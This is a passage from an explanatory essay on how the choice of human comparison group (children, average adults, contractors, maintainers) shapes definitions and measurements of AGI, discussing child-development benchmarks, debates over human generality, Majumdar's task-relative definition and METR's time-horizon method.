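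One axis of the map follows the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages. Up to about age two, infants learn to perceive, grasp and move. From two to six, they can represent things in words, drawings and memories but can't yet coordinate these representations logically. From six to adolescence, they master basic reasoning about classes and numbers. After that, they learn to reason about hypothetical events. The other axis comes from Lev Vygotsky, who studied how children develop with the help of other people and of tools such as books and calculators.

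The group then placed test settings on the map. One was the preschool that Bugaj and Goertzel had proposed for early-stage systems in *AGI Preschool* (2009). In the roadmap's version, a robot or simulated character uses areas for blocks, balls, objects to handle, conversation and acting. It has to show kinds of thinking similar to a child's, but does not have to imitate a child exactly. In other settings the machine works through the grade-school reading curriculum, attends a high-school class as a figure on a large screen, or makes coffee in a stranger's house.

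Some of the sample tasks test what the machine can already do. For example, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is watching. Sam leaves the room, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam comes back, the machine has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. Other tasks test learning. For example, the machine has to learn to build a shape such as a pyramid from blocks, and it should learn faster when the teacher explains the job in words than from imitation and rewards alone. A language model might get the ball question right because its training data included other versions of the puzzle. That would help much less with the block task, which measures how much the explanation speeds up learning.

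In the coffee test, the robot may ask the householder questions but may not get physical help. Adams and colleagues estimate that a ten-year-old could make coffee in the vast majority of homes after a week of watching and practicing in various homes.

Adams and colleagues' map follows the order in which children develop, but they did not require machines to follow that order. Some researchers work on perception and movement first, while others begin with language and logic. The decision was fair to the researchers, but it means that a machine's place on the map cannot be read as an age, since a machine might pass a high-school test and still fail in the preschool.

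Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence*, want to measure a system's "cognitive age". They built a virtual home and chose eight tasks that require the thinking and motor skills of five- and six-year-olds, such as packing a suitcase, tidying a desk and doing puzzles. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, each attempted every task 10 to 15 times. The models scored close to 30 points out of 100 on simpler tasks, such as understanding what a button does. They did better on tasks where language mattered, such as choosing a gift, and worse at puzzles and cleaning a room.

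These are older models, and the researchers had to add modules that let the models see and act in the virtual home. A low score for tidying may therefore reflect the modules as much as the model. The difference between the scores for choosing gifts and cleaning rooms is also a problem for the idea of a cognitive age, because it would not be visible in a single number.

### Models and children on the same questions

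Chen and colleagues' BabyVision test uses still pictures, which avoids the problem of movement. It has 388 questions of 22 types, in which people or models must spot small differences, follow lines, imagine solid shapes or complete patterns. The team consulted textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, and discarded pictures that depended on reading or cultural knowledge.

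Sixteen adults with at least a bachelor's degree took the whole test. For children, the team made a 20-question version that fits into one 45-minute class period. Twenty children in each of four age groups (3, 6, 10 and 12) took it, all from one school population. The scores for the short version below are approximate readings from a chart, as given in The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*:

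| Test-taker | 20 questions | All 388 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | not tested | 94.1% |
| 12-year-olds | about 88% | not tested |
| 6-year-olds | about 65% | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 45% | 49.7% |
| 3-year-olds | about 40% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | about 20% | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 12% | 14.2% |
| Grok 4 | about 5% | 16.2% |

Only Gemini 3 Pro beat the three-year-olds, and it was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. Chen and colleagues think models fail because they turn pictures into something like a verbal description before reasoning about them, and the description loses the exact curve of an edge or the path of a line through a crossing. In one of their examples, Gemini has to follow tangled lines from pieces of trash to the right bins, but it switches lines at a crossing and sends the apple core to the wrong bin.

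The comparison with the youngest children is less reliable than it looks. Three-year-olds averaged 40%, so they got about 12 of the 20 questions wrong, although Chen and colleagues write that they solve such tasks "effortlessly". Each question is worth five points, so Gemini's lead over them is about one question. Scores on the short version are also only a rough guide to scores on the long one, where Grok 4 scored three times as high as it did on the short version. The gap between the best model and adults is much more reliable because it is based on all 388 questions.

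A second test from January 2026, *KidVis* (2026), gave a similar result with far fewer children. Three children aged six and seven averaged 95 out of 100 across six visual abilities, while GPT-5 scored 67, Gemini 2.5 Pro 66 and GPT-4o 40. Three children are too few to show what is normal for their age, but the models' scores can still be compared with each other. GPT-5 scored 27 points higher than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released the year before. Both tests covered models from 2025 or earlier, and at this rate of improvement the weakness may not last.

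Six-year-olds also scored differently on the two tests, about 65% on BabyVision's short version and 95% on KidVis. A model that scored 67% would be level with them on the first test and far behind them on the second.

### Why a model has no developmental age

Age equivalents come from tests for schoolchildren. Adams and colleagues trace them to Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, whose 1905 scale for French children came with norms for each age. A child's mental age is the age at which the average child gets the same score. In 1916 Lewis Terman divided mental age by actual age to get the intelligence quotient, which testers multiply by 100. An eight-year-old who does as well as the average ten-year-old therefore has an IQ of 125.

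A single number, such as a mental age, is a useful summary of a child's abilities because they grow together. Adams and colleagues point out that the same person can be much better in one area than in another, but only within limits. A teacher told that a pupil has a mental age of ten can be confident that the pupil can follow a line across a page.

A model's scores on different tests can correspond to very different ages. Linear interpolation between the scores of three- and six-year-olds on the short BabyVision test gives Gemini 3 Pro a visual age of about three years and seven months. GPT-5.2 scored below the three-year-olds, so this method can't give it an age. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 92.8% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures covering 30 disciplines, which suggests an age of at least 21. The average of the two ages is about 12, but 12-year-olds scored nearly twice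 as high as Gemini 3 Pro on the BabyVision test, and very few of them could pass a university examination.

This contrast arises partly because MMMU also tests language and knowledge. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models could score 42.9% on it without seeing the pictures. Testing vision separately from knowledge still does not give a model a consistent age equivalent. On BabyVision, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83% on one type of line-following question and 13% on another, while adults scored 100% and about 90%.

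A model could match six-year-olds' scores on every type of question and still get different questions wrong, for different reasons. Some researchers therefore compare the whole pattern of answers, including the mistakes. According to *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), a comparison of vision-language models with children, such studies have lacked children's data spanning both ages and tasks. In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, an article about an earlier test from Peng's group, Goertzel doubts that any single test could settle whether a system has general intelligence, because systems will do well on different dimensions. He still thinks standard tests are useful for tracking progress.

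### Separating learning from schooling

The best argument for comparing machines with children is that children have had little schooling. A good mark in a law examination may reflect years of reading, and a machine can do that reading in training. A six-year-old has read almost nothing, so reading can't explain her success with a new kind of puzzle. Adams and colleagues add that play and conversation use perception, movement, language and social understanding together, and that psychologists already have many tests for young children.

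This argument works much better as a case for learning like children than for matching their scores. A six-year-old has not studied for the test, but a machine may have been trained for it. Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 training examples of the same kinds as their test questions to see how training affects the scores. If a model reached 65% after training on thousands of such puzzles, it would match a six-year-old's score, but this would not show that it could learn like one.

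"Child-level" also means little without an age, because the average score on BabyVision's short version rose by about 25 points between the ages of three and six. Vygotsky stressed that children can do things with a parent or teacher that they can't yet do alone, so a child's level also depends on how much help the tester gives. Chen and colleagues warn that their results could differ in other populations and cultures.

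Young children are hard to test, too. The BabyVision questions average 26 words, which a three-year-old has to hear from an adult, understand and remember while looking at the picture. A child may answer wrongly out of boredom or because they misunderstood the question. The University of Waterloo's *A better vision test for toddlers* reports that children under three tend to struggle with the usual picture tests of eyesight, but that most can manage from 18 months if they only have to point to the odd shape out. The low scores of BabyVision's three-year-olds may likewise partly reflect the test's format rather than their vision, in which case the models are further behind than the table suggests.

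Comparing learning directly would avoid some of these problems, but it needs a fair starting point. A language model has already processed far more text than a child hears, so it does not begin with Turing's blank sheets, and Sutskever's teenager has had years of school. One solution is to give a child and a machine the same lessons in something new to both and count how much practice each needs. The coffee test would come close to this if its rules gave the robot and a child the same week of practice, although it would require a capable robot and many households willing to take part.

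## The argument that no one group of humans can ground the definition

Educated adults, skilled professionals, secondary-school graduates and children each set a different standard for AGI, and each standard has drawbacks. Some writers think that no other group would do better, because no group of people can ground the definition. They have made different parts of the case, which together come to five premises:

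1. Human ability varies so widely that a high standard excludes most people, while machines soon meet a low one.
2. Nobody is good at everything, so a standard that combines many abilities describes no actual person.
3. What adults can do depends on their schooling, culture and tools as well as their intelligence.
4. Children and unschooled adults are generally intelligent but fail tests written for educated adults, so passing those tests can't be what general intelligence is.
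5. Human ability suits particular tasks, so it is a poor model of generality.

These premises could support a weak or a strong conclusion. The weak conclusion is that no group has a special claim to be the standard, so any choice is a convention adopted for a purpose. The strong conclusion is that a definition of AGI should drop the comparison with humans. The first four premises are about which people to choose and how to test them, so they support at most the weak conclusion. Only the claim that human ability is a poor model of generality gives a reason to drop the comparison.

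### 1. Ability varies widely

Companies rarely specify which humans they mean when they define AGI. Microsoft has said that AGI often means the point at which AI can match human performance at all tasks. OpenAI defines it as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and Google defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that "humans" in each definition could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average over all of humanity.

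The phrase "anything a human can do" is especially misleading because it sounds like ordinary ability but requires a machine to match the best of eight billion people at each task. Some human can discover new laws of physics, and another can interpret between Finnish and Korean, so the machine has to do both. Other high standards are more explicit. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about whether machines will match human intelligence by 2040, in which the humans are graduate students in physics, mathematics and computer science from leading research universities. The machine has to outscore at least two of three such students in a two-hour exam, which very few people could do.

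However, variation among people does not by itself rule out a standard. People's heights vary, but a builder can still make doorways that 99% of people can walk through without stooping. A definition of AGI can likewise specify a percentile of human ability. A low standard is also not wrong just because machines soon meet it, since a correct definition stays correct after something satisfies it.

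A builder makes doorways tall enough for 99% of people so that they don't hit their heads, but nothing about intelligence itself favors the 50th percentile over the 20th or the 90th. Anyone who names a percentile needs some other reason for it, such as wanting early warning of a danger or wanting to know whose jobs are at risk.

### 2. Nobody is good at everything

*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, remarks that very few people are equally good at all kinds of intelligence. If ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (1/2¹⁰) would be above the median on all of them. If the scores were jointly normal and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the proportion would still be only one in eleven.

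To derive the figure of one in eleven, give each person eleven independent draws from the same normal distribution with mean zero. *Z*₁ to *Z*₁₀ are for the ten abilities, and *Z*₀ is a handicap that affects all of them. The score on ability *i* is then

*X*ᵢ = *Z*ᵢ − *Z*₀

Half the variance of each score comes from the shared handicap, so any two scores have a correlation of 0.5. The median score is zero, so a person is above the median on all ten abilities exactly when *Z*₀ is smaller than each of the other ten draws. All eleven draws are equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of this is 1 in 11.

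A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. A single general factor would then account for 55% of the variation among the ten scores, which is within the usual range for people. Even with a correlation of 0.8 between every pair, only 23% of people would be above the median on everything. Moving the bar has a large effect:

| Score required on each of ten abilities | People who pass if abilities are independent | People who pass if every correlation is 0.5 |
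|---|---|---|
| Above the 90th percentile | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 620 |
| Above the 50th percentile | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| Above the 14th percentile | about 1 in 5 | about 1 in 2 |

The last row shows that the premise is false as a general claim about combined standards, though it holds for the demanding ones that most proposals use. A combined standard describes hardly anyone if it sets a high bar on each ability, but with a low enough bar it describes half of the population. Even that lower standard would not be trivial for a machine, since GPT-5 would fail on memory storage. Someone still has to decide that half is the right share of people to include.

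A psychologist might object that general intelligence doesn't require being good at everything. Krakauer is surprised that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to psychology, which already has a definition of it. In that tradition, general intelligence is *g*, which can exist even if everyone has weaknesses. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) reply in *Unsocial Intelligence* that factor analysis can show that a common cause might explain the correlations between test scores, but can't rule out other causes. Treating *g* as shorthand for the correlations would avoid that problem. But on either reading, *g* concerns how scores vary across a population, and a definition of AGI would still need to specify how much *g* a machine must have.

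Another option is to compare the machine with a group of people working together. A hospital can be good at surgery, accounting and cooking even though no employee is good at all three. *Unsocial Intelligence* contrasts the usual focus on individuals with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view, which also considers the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity. A collective standard avoids the problem that each person is good at only some things. However, nobody could test humanity as a whole, and a machine that matched a whole hospital would far exceed what most people mean by human-level.

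### 3. Schooling, culture and tools

Suppose identical twins grow up apart. One goes to university and becomes an accountant, while the other leaves school at eight to herd goats. At forty, the accountant would do far better on the tests that Hendrycks and colleagues use, and much of the difference would come from her schooling. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human" is not a well-defined standard, because people differ in culture, upbringing, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks on which to compare them.

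Critics have long made similar complaints about intelligence tests for people. *Unsocial Intelligence* reviews some of these complaints, including evidence that teachers' expectations and stereotypes affect groups of test-takers differently. Disability advocates add that standardized tests ignore how well a disabled person can do in a supportive social setting. A definition of AGI that uses such tests also adopts their assumptions about which abilities matter.

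Schooling can't simply be subtracted from ability, though, because it gives people practice in abstract reasoning as well as teaching them facts. The accountant may have become better at solving unfamiliar problems. For many purposes, it also doesn't matter where an ability came from. An employer who needs accounts done will hire the twin who can do them. A performance definition can therefore use adult scores even though they reflect schooling.

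A more promising reply is to define AGI as a machine that can do any computer task as well as the median person, once both have had the same suitable training for it. Most people in the world can't play chess, but the median person could play a reasonable game after a month of lessons, and that would be the standard. This definition also wouldn't penalize the machine for lacking information that no one has given it, such as a company's confidential procedures. The remaining problem is choosing which earlier education to assume, since a month's course in statistics will do much more for someone who already knows algebra.

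Tools raise the same difficulty. Majumdar would require any claim about AGI to state a budget for computing power, memory, examples, time and tools. This would make comparisons precise, but people would still have to choose the budget.

### 4. Intelligent people who would fail

General intelligence can't be the ability to pass a test for educated adults. A bright six-year-old and the goat herder would both fail such a test, yet both are generally intelligent.

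A defender of performance definitions can reject the example of the child. A six-year-old can't do most of what adults do, and calling her generally intelligent may only be a prediction about what she will learn. The example convinces only someone who already thinks general intelligence is mainly a capacity to learn.

The goat herder is harder to dismiss, because he is a counterexample even under a definition based on performance. He can find his way across difficult country, bargain at a market, bring up children and manage a household's money. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart note that the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield finds human flexibility in everyday activities like these rather than in the abilities of chess grandmasters or Nobel laureates. The herder already does a wide range of things well, and an academic test leaves out most of them.

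*A bad definition of AGI*, a critique of Hendrycks and colleagues' test, distinguishes the claim that some AGIs would score 100% from the claim that all of them would. Intelligent people who fail the test are counterexamples only to the second claim. A full score could still be good evidence of general intelligence, just as a marathon medal is good evidence of fitness even though most fit people have never won one. But a definition has to give the conditions that anything must meet to be an AGI, so good evidence is not enough. The critique warns that if the test is used as a definition, people might live with obvious AGIs for a hundred years while those AGIs keep failing it.

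The critique also gives an example unrelated to schooling, from Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. An alien called a tine is only about as intelligent as a wolf, but four or five of them can exchange thoughts by sound and form one person. A machine could have the same design, and the critique argues that it would fail Hendrycks and colleagues' test, because they switch off external tools and so assume that a mind is a single unit. The example weakens their test less than it seems to, because they have no evident objection to a mind in several parts. They object to using a search tool in place of memory, but they suggest adding a memory module as a real solution.

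### 5. Whether people are general at all

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that people think they are general because they can't see how specialized they are. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange.

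LeCun's example was chess. Good play involves exploring a huge tree of possible moves, which people do badly because they lack the memory for it. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) develop the point in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun co-wrote. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player in history, but it is no longer hard to write a program that plays much better, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. Walking, by contrast, is easy for people because evolution shaped them for it, but it has proved harder for machines than chess. This contrast is known as Moravec's paradox.

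Goldfeder and colleagues argue that two ideas of human generality make the same mistake: they define "general" by the range of human tasks, then conclude that humans are general. One idea is that an educated person can already do many kinds of things, from planning to fine handwork. The other is that people can specialize in anything, whether medicine or plumbing.

Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to perform well in every possible environment. He accepted that any finite system must specialize to some extent. But a general system, in his sense, could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks the brain comes close to this. He also found it remarkable that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess and build a Boeing 747. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have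 limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Their reply is right about Hassabis's theoretical argument. With unlimited time and memory, a home computer from 1980 could also compute anything computable, and nobody thinks it was generally intelligent. But their own standard doesn't distinguish between systems any better, because every finite system can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Hassabis's point about chess and aircraft is more relevant. People have done well at many tasks that evolution did not prepare them for, while other animals and chess programs have not. This makes people more general than those systems, even if nothing is completely general.

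The theorem behind this dispute is known as "no free lunch". Every learning method does equally well on average across all possible problems. Suppose the problem is to predict the third digit of a three-digit binary sequence from the first two. There are eight possible sequences. Whatever rule a learner uses, it predicts the same third digit for both sequences that begin with 00, so it is right about one of them and wrong about the other. The same holds for 01, 10 and 11, so every rule is right about exactly four of the eight. A learner can do better only if some sequences are more common than others and its assumptions match the common ones. The theorem shows that every learner has to suit some problems more than others. It doesn't show that human assumptions are bad, and they may be very good for the problems that actually come up.

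### General at which tasks?

Majumdar makes this dependence on tasks part of the definition. In *The Relativity of AGI*, a system *A* can only be an AGI relative to a set of tasks *T*, a distribution *μ* that gives how often each task comes up, a measure of performance *Π* and a budget *B*:

AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, *Π*, *B*)

The system must meet nine conditions. It must succeed at most tasks drawn from *μ*, reach competence at a new task after limited practice, benefit from earlier tasks, combine its skills and cope with small changes to a task. The other four are about pursuing goals, using tools, judging its own chances of success and obeying constraints.

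Majumdar's first theorem is that the same system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof takes a system that is better at one task than at a second and sets the pass mark between its two scores. The system then passes if every task drawn is the first one and fails if every task is the second. This shows little more than that an average depends on its weights, and nobody would call a system general for doing one task. The proof also covers only pass marks, so it does not show that the system meets the other conditions, such as benefiting from earlier tasks.

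The theorem about small changes is more interesting. Suppose a definition requires success on 95% of tasks, and a system fails on 2%. If testers replace a fraction *η* of the mix with tasks that the system can't do, its failure rate becomes

0.02(1 − *η*) + *η*

This goes above 5% once *η* is slightly more than 3%, so the machine can lose its AGI status after a modest change in the mix, even though the machine has not changed. Majumdar claims that arbitrarily small changes are enough, but for this condition that is true only of a system already at the limit. A further theorem shows that requiring a good average score under every possible mix amounts to requiring a good score on every task, because the mix could consist entirely of the system's worst task. No human would meet that requirement.

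These results matter for choosing a comparison group because each group does a different mix of tasks. Educated adults write essays and do algebra, while herders track the weather and tend livestock. Anyone who defines AGI by naming a group without naming tasks has probably chosen some tasks by accident.

Majumdar also argues that no computable procedure could certify every AGI and reject everything else. The argument relies on a result like Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given nontrivial behavioral property. The same limit applies to ordinary software, but engineers still test it. The limit would matter little for a definition with a finite list of tasks and a time limit, because testers could run every task.

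### What the premises support

Together, the premises make a good case for the weak conclusion. Percentiles, training, tools and tasks can all be specified precisely, but someone has to choose each of them for a reason that does not come from the nature of intelligence. Some choices are still better than others, just as eighteen is a better voting age than three or sixty even though no age is naturally the right one.

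The best choice depends on what the definition is for. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, distinguishes four purposes:

- Settling whether a particular system is an AGI requires a test on which independent evaluators would agree.
- Giving different organizations a shared vocabulary requires less precision.
- Forecasting requires something that researchers can measure over time.
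- Triggering safety measures requires a definition that applies early, even at the cost of some false alarms.

A comparison group can suit one of these purposes and not another. A regulator worried about biological weapons might compare machines with trained biologists and ignore unrelated skills, such as writing poetry. Ordinary workers in each occupation would be a better group for forecasting unemployment. Aguilera Briones also wants to record who wrote a definition, who gains if a machine meets it and who can change it. If a definition doesn't state its comparison group, a company can pick a convenient one after seeing the results.

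The strong conclusion has much less support. Human ability may be an imperfect model of generality, but a definition that leaves people out still needs some way to choose tasks and set a pass mark. Aguilera Briones accepts that an absolute threshold or a formal property could do this, but the main examples of definitions in that study all compare machines with humans. Goldfeder and colleagues drop the claim that people are general, but even they define their replacement for AGI, superhuman adaptable intelligence, partly as the ability to learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do.

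Goldfeder and colleagues answer the objection that their complaint is only about the word "general" by arguing that a field's name for its final goal affects what it tries to build. They say that believing humans to be general has led researchers to pursue the narrow goal of imitating people. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to human thinking, from human-level intelligence, which achieves comparable results by any means. A human comparison group only has to set the level, so researchers can use one without copying how people think.

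### Whether the definition should include most people

Many people who accept that the standard is a convention still disagree about where to set it, and people who worry about AI have argued both sides online. One side argues that a definition of general intelligence has to include at least the average human, and probably most humans, because people are the standard example of general intelligence. On this view, a definition that excludes nearly all of them is flawed, even if its threshold is useful.

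Supporters of this view also think demanding definitions are dangerous, because if AGI means matching the best human at everything, it will seem far away until very late and the public will miss the earlier steps. These supporters would call a system "baby AGI" if it can solve unfamiliar problems at a level within the human range, even if below average. "Weak AGI" would reason at a human level but might lack long-term memory or perception, and "strong AGI" would do everything the average person can do on a computer. Machines that match or surpass the best humans would already count as superintelligence.

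The opposing view is that a definition of AGI that includes most humans is useless for warning about dangerous systems, which is the purpose that made the term important. Most people could not do the scientific and technical work that has changed the world, so a machine at their level would not be especially dangerous. For years, people read that AGI might kill everyone. If a writer now uses the term for a chatbot that reasons about as well as an average adult, readers will either panic about the chatbot or stop worrying about the systems in those warnings.

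Defenders of the inclusive definition reply that the best-known warnings were about superintelligence, and that tradition is not a good enough reason to keep a muddled term when a clearer one is available. The history of the word gives some support to each side. Gubrud's original definition was about military and industrial power, which supports the demanding side. In their roadmap, Adams and colleagues aimed for a machine that people could teach as they teach a child, which fits the inclusive side better.

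The dispute exists partly because many people wrongly assumed that a machine able to converse, write programs and analyze equations would also be able to do the other things people do on a computer. On that assumption, "AGI" could refer to both general reasoning and the power to transform the world. Once machines had some of these abilities without the rest, people had to choose which part of the old meaning to keep. Warnings that name the feared ability directly are safer, because they still apply if a system acquires that ability before it meets anyone's definition of AGI. For describing general intelligence, the inclusive side has the better case, because a description of something people have should not exclude almost everyone.

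### Vague terms and stated levels

A term can be useful without a precise definition. People use the word "bald" successfully, though nobody can give the number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of privacy. Some scholars think disagreement about the meaning of privacy is desirable because it lets the concept adapt to new technology and social conditions. Philosophers call such terms "essentially contested concepts". These terms combine description with a judgment of value, so people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about how to apply the terms. *Unsocial Intelligence* makes a similar case about intelligence, which it compares with health and well-being.

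Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue that the shared term "AGI" hides disagreement about what to build, and that researchers should pursue several specific goals instead. A vague term can name a field of research or a conference topic, but it causes trouble when money or legal rights depend on its meaning. *Pathways to AGI* observes that a contract can use AGI as a threshold, which changes both companies' incentives even if the technology stays the same. A judge interpreting such a contract would need to know which humans the companies meant as the comparison group.

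Defining AGI by levels is a compromise between leaving the term vague and setting a single threshold. Saying that a system performs better than an unskilled person but worse than the median professional is more informative than saying it is or isn't AGI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares two kinds of scale. The levels proposed by Morris and colleagues rise with performance relative to people, while those of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rise with the number and variety of tasks, up to the full range of human cognitive tasks. A system could therefore rank high on one scale and low on the other.

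Levels deal well with the wide variation in human ability, because nobody has to pick one point in the range. They help less with uneven abilities, since a machine may be at the top level for mathematics and below the lowest for memory. Somebody also has to choose where each level begins. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart add that Morris and colleagues want one set of levels both to assess risks and to measure progress, and that the best levels for one purpose may not be best for the other.

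### Dropping "human-level"

Some people would keep the term AGI but stop calling it "human-level". When machines were far behind people at almost everything, the phrase gave a rough idea of the direction of progress. Now that machines are ahead in some areas and behind in others, it wrongly suggests a machine that resembles a person. But even without the phrase, if AGI still means doing any cognitive task at least as well as a human, the definition depends on which human is meant.

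Others want to avoid the idea of a human level of intelligence because it suggests a single scale with an important change at the human mark, and they think neither exists. A machine that went from being smarter than 49% of people to smarter than 51% would not suddenly become more dangerous. A machine could also do great harm without being a good composer or art historian. AI Impacts likewise warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any system technically reaches that level.

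One alternative is to name the ability that would matter. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, uses the term PASTA for AI that could automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Such AI would not need to be good at everything people do, and observers could look for its effects in the pace of research.

The term "human-level" still has a clear meaning when the task and the comparison group are specified. For example, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy better than most players but worse than the best is human-level at that game.

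## How the choice of people tested changes a result

Two groups of skilled people can set very different standards on the same task. METR, a research organization that tests how well AI systems work on their own, had outside contractors and the code's regular maintainers make several of the same software repairs. The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. METR measures AI progress by how long tasks take people, so its results depend on which people it times.

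### AI progress in human working time

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 170 software and research tasks. The easiest, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds. Writing a script to convert data between formats takes about an hour, and the hardest tasks take a working day or more.

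Each model attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the time people needed for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* is how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon should therefore succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, so the model may need much less than two hours.

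The human times came from more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. METR's own employees did the shortest tasks. For the rest, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years of experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR recorded their screens as they worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents. On most of the longer tasks, they earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other contractors.

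METR counts only successful attempts when it estimates a task's length, and on the longer tasks 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another person four hours counts as two hours long. Leaving out the failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, which makes the models' time horizons too short.

Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to the contractors. METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, but their 50% horizon was only about 90 minutes. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes, so by this measure it had already outperformed them. Kwa and colleagues do not accept that conclusion, because some contractors lacked the expertise for a task and the pay scheme rewarded them for giving up early and moving on to something easier. A description like "professionals with five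 years of experience" therefore leaves out how much reason they had to try hard.

That omission can change the result greatly. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an online analysis, proposes comparing a model's success rate with the human success rate at each task length instead of a fixed 50%. Because the contractors failed so often on long tasks, this method strongly favors the models. A related post is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*. But if properly motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's contractors on the longest tasks, the same method would give Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 35.9 minutes. The estimated date at which models reach human level changes much less, from early to late 2026.

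### Contractors and maintainers

Kwa and colleagues compared the contractors with people who knew the code, using five recent issues from an internal METR repository (a project's store of code). They split one issue in two, making six tasks, and have times from both groups for four of them. Maintainers graded the work from 0 to 1, where 1 meant they could use it as it was and 0.25 meant it needed changes first.

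| Repair | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Contractor's score | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plotting step that crashed | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Missing weights in a statistical routine | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half of the divided issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 0.75 | 0 |

For the third repair, the contractor worked on a slightly different version. The second ratio is probably too low, because the contractor spent 113 minutes without producing a usable repair.

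The contractors were competent programmers, but they didn't know this project, and some had to look up the tools it used. The models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the code. Adding the comments was among the quickest jobs for a maintainer, but none of the three models tested managed it in about 30 attempts.

OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the three, had a horizon of about 39 minutes. All four repairs were well within that horizon by the maintainers' times, so o1 should usually have succeeded if those are the right measure of length, but by the contractors' times all four were beyond it, and o1 should have failed more often than not. Its average score was 0.43, which fits the contractors' times better, though there were only four repairs and o1 did either well or terribly on each. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or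 a freelancer, and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a day's work for an experienced employee.

In January, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, before correcting a statistical error in March that affected its measurements. If an evaluator had timed maintainers instead, the reported horizon might have been between about 18 minutes (320 divided by 18) and 64 minutes (320 divided by 5), even though the model's successes and failures would be the same.

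However, those ratios may not apply to long tasks. The contractors needed 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes more than the maintainers, an average of about 80. That difference could equally be a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the project or a multiple of the maintainer's time. If it is fixed, a task that takes a contractor 320 minutes would take a maintainer about 240, and the horizon would fall only to four hours. None of the four repairs took a maintainer more than 20 minutes, so they can't show which explanation is right.

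A second comparison by Kwa and colleagues gives some support for a fixed time overhead. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, includes estimates of how long each would take an engineer who had spent a few hours learning the code. METR's contractors averaged 33 minutes on four repairs labeled as taking under 15 minutes, which Kwa and colleagues had counted as 3.9 minutes each. On two repairs labeled as one to four hours, they averaged 132 minutes, close to the assumed 120.

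The choice of people can therefore affect how fast the measured time horizon grows, as well as how long it is. If one group always took ten times as long as another, every horizon would change by the same factor and the doubling time would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving the horizons would delay the forecast date of AI that can do a month's work by only about 0.6 years. By the same reasoning, dividing them by 5 to 18 would delay it by about 1.4 to 2.5 years. But if the gap between the groups shrinks as tasks get longer, the growth rate changes too. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon grew about sixfold on METR's tasks and about 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified. The tasks also differed, so the human times may explain only part of the difference in growth.

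Timing average software engineers would have the opposite effect and give the same model a longer horizon, because they would take longer than the contractors did. Kwa and colleagues think their contractors were much more skilled than the average engineer.

### Few people have done the longest tasks

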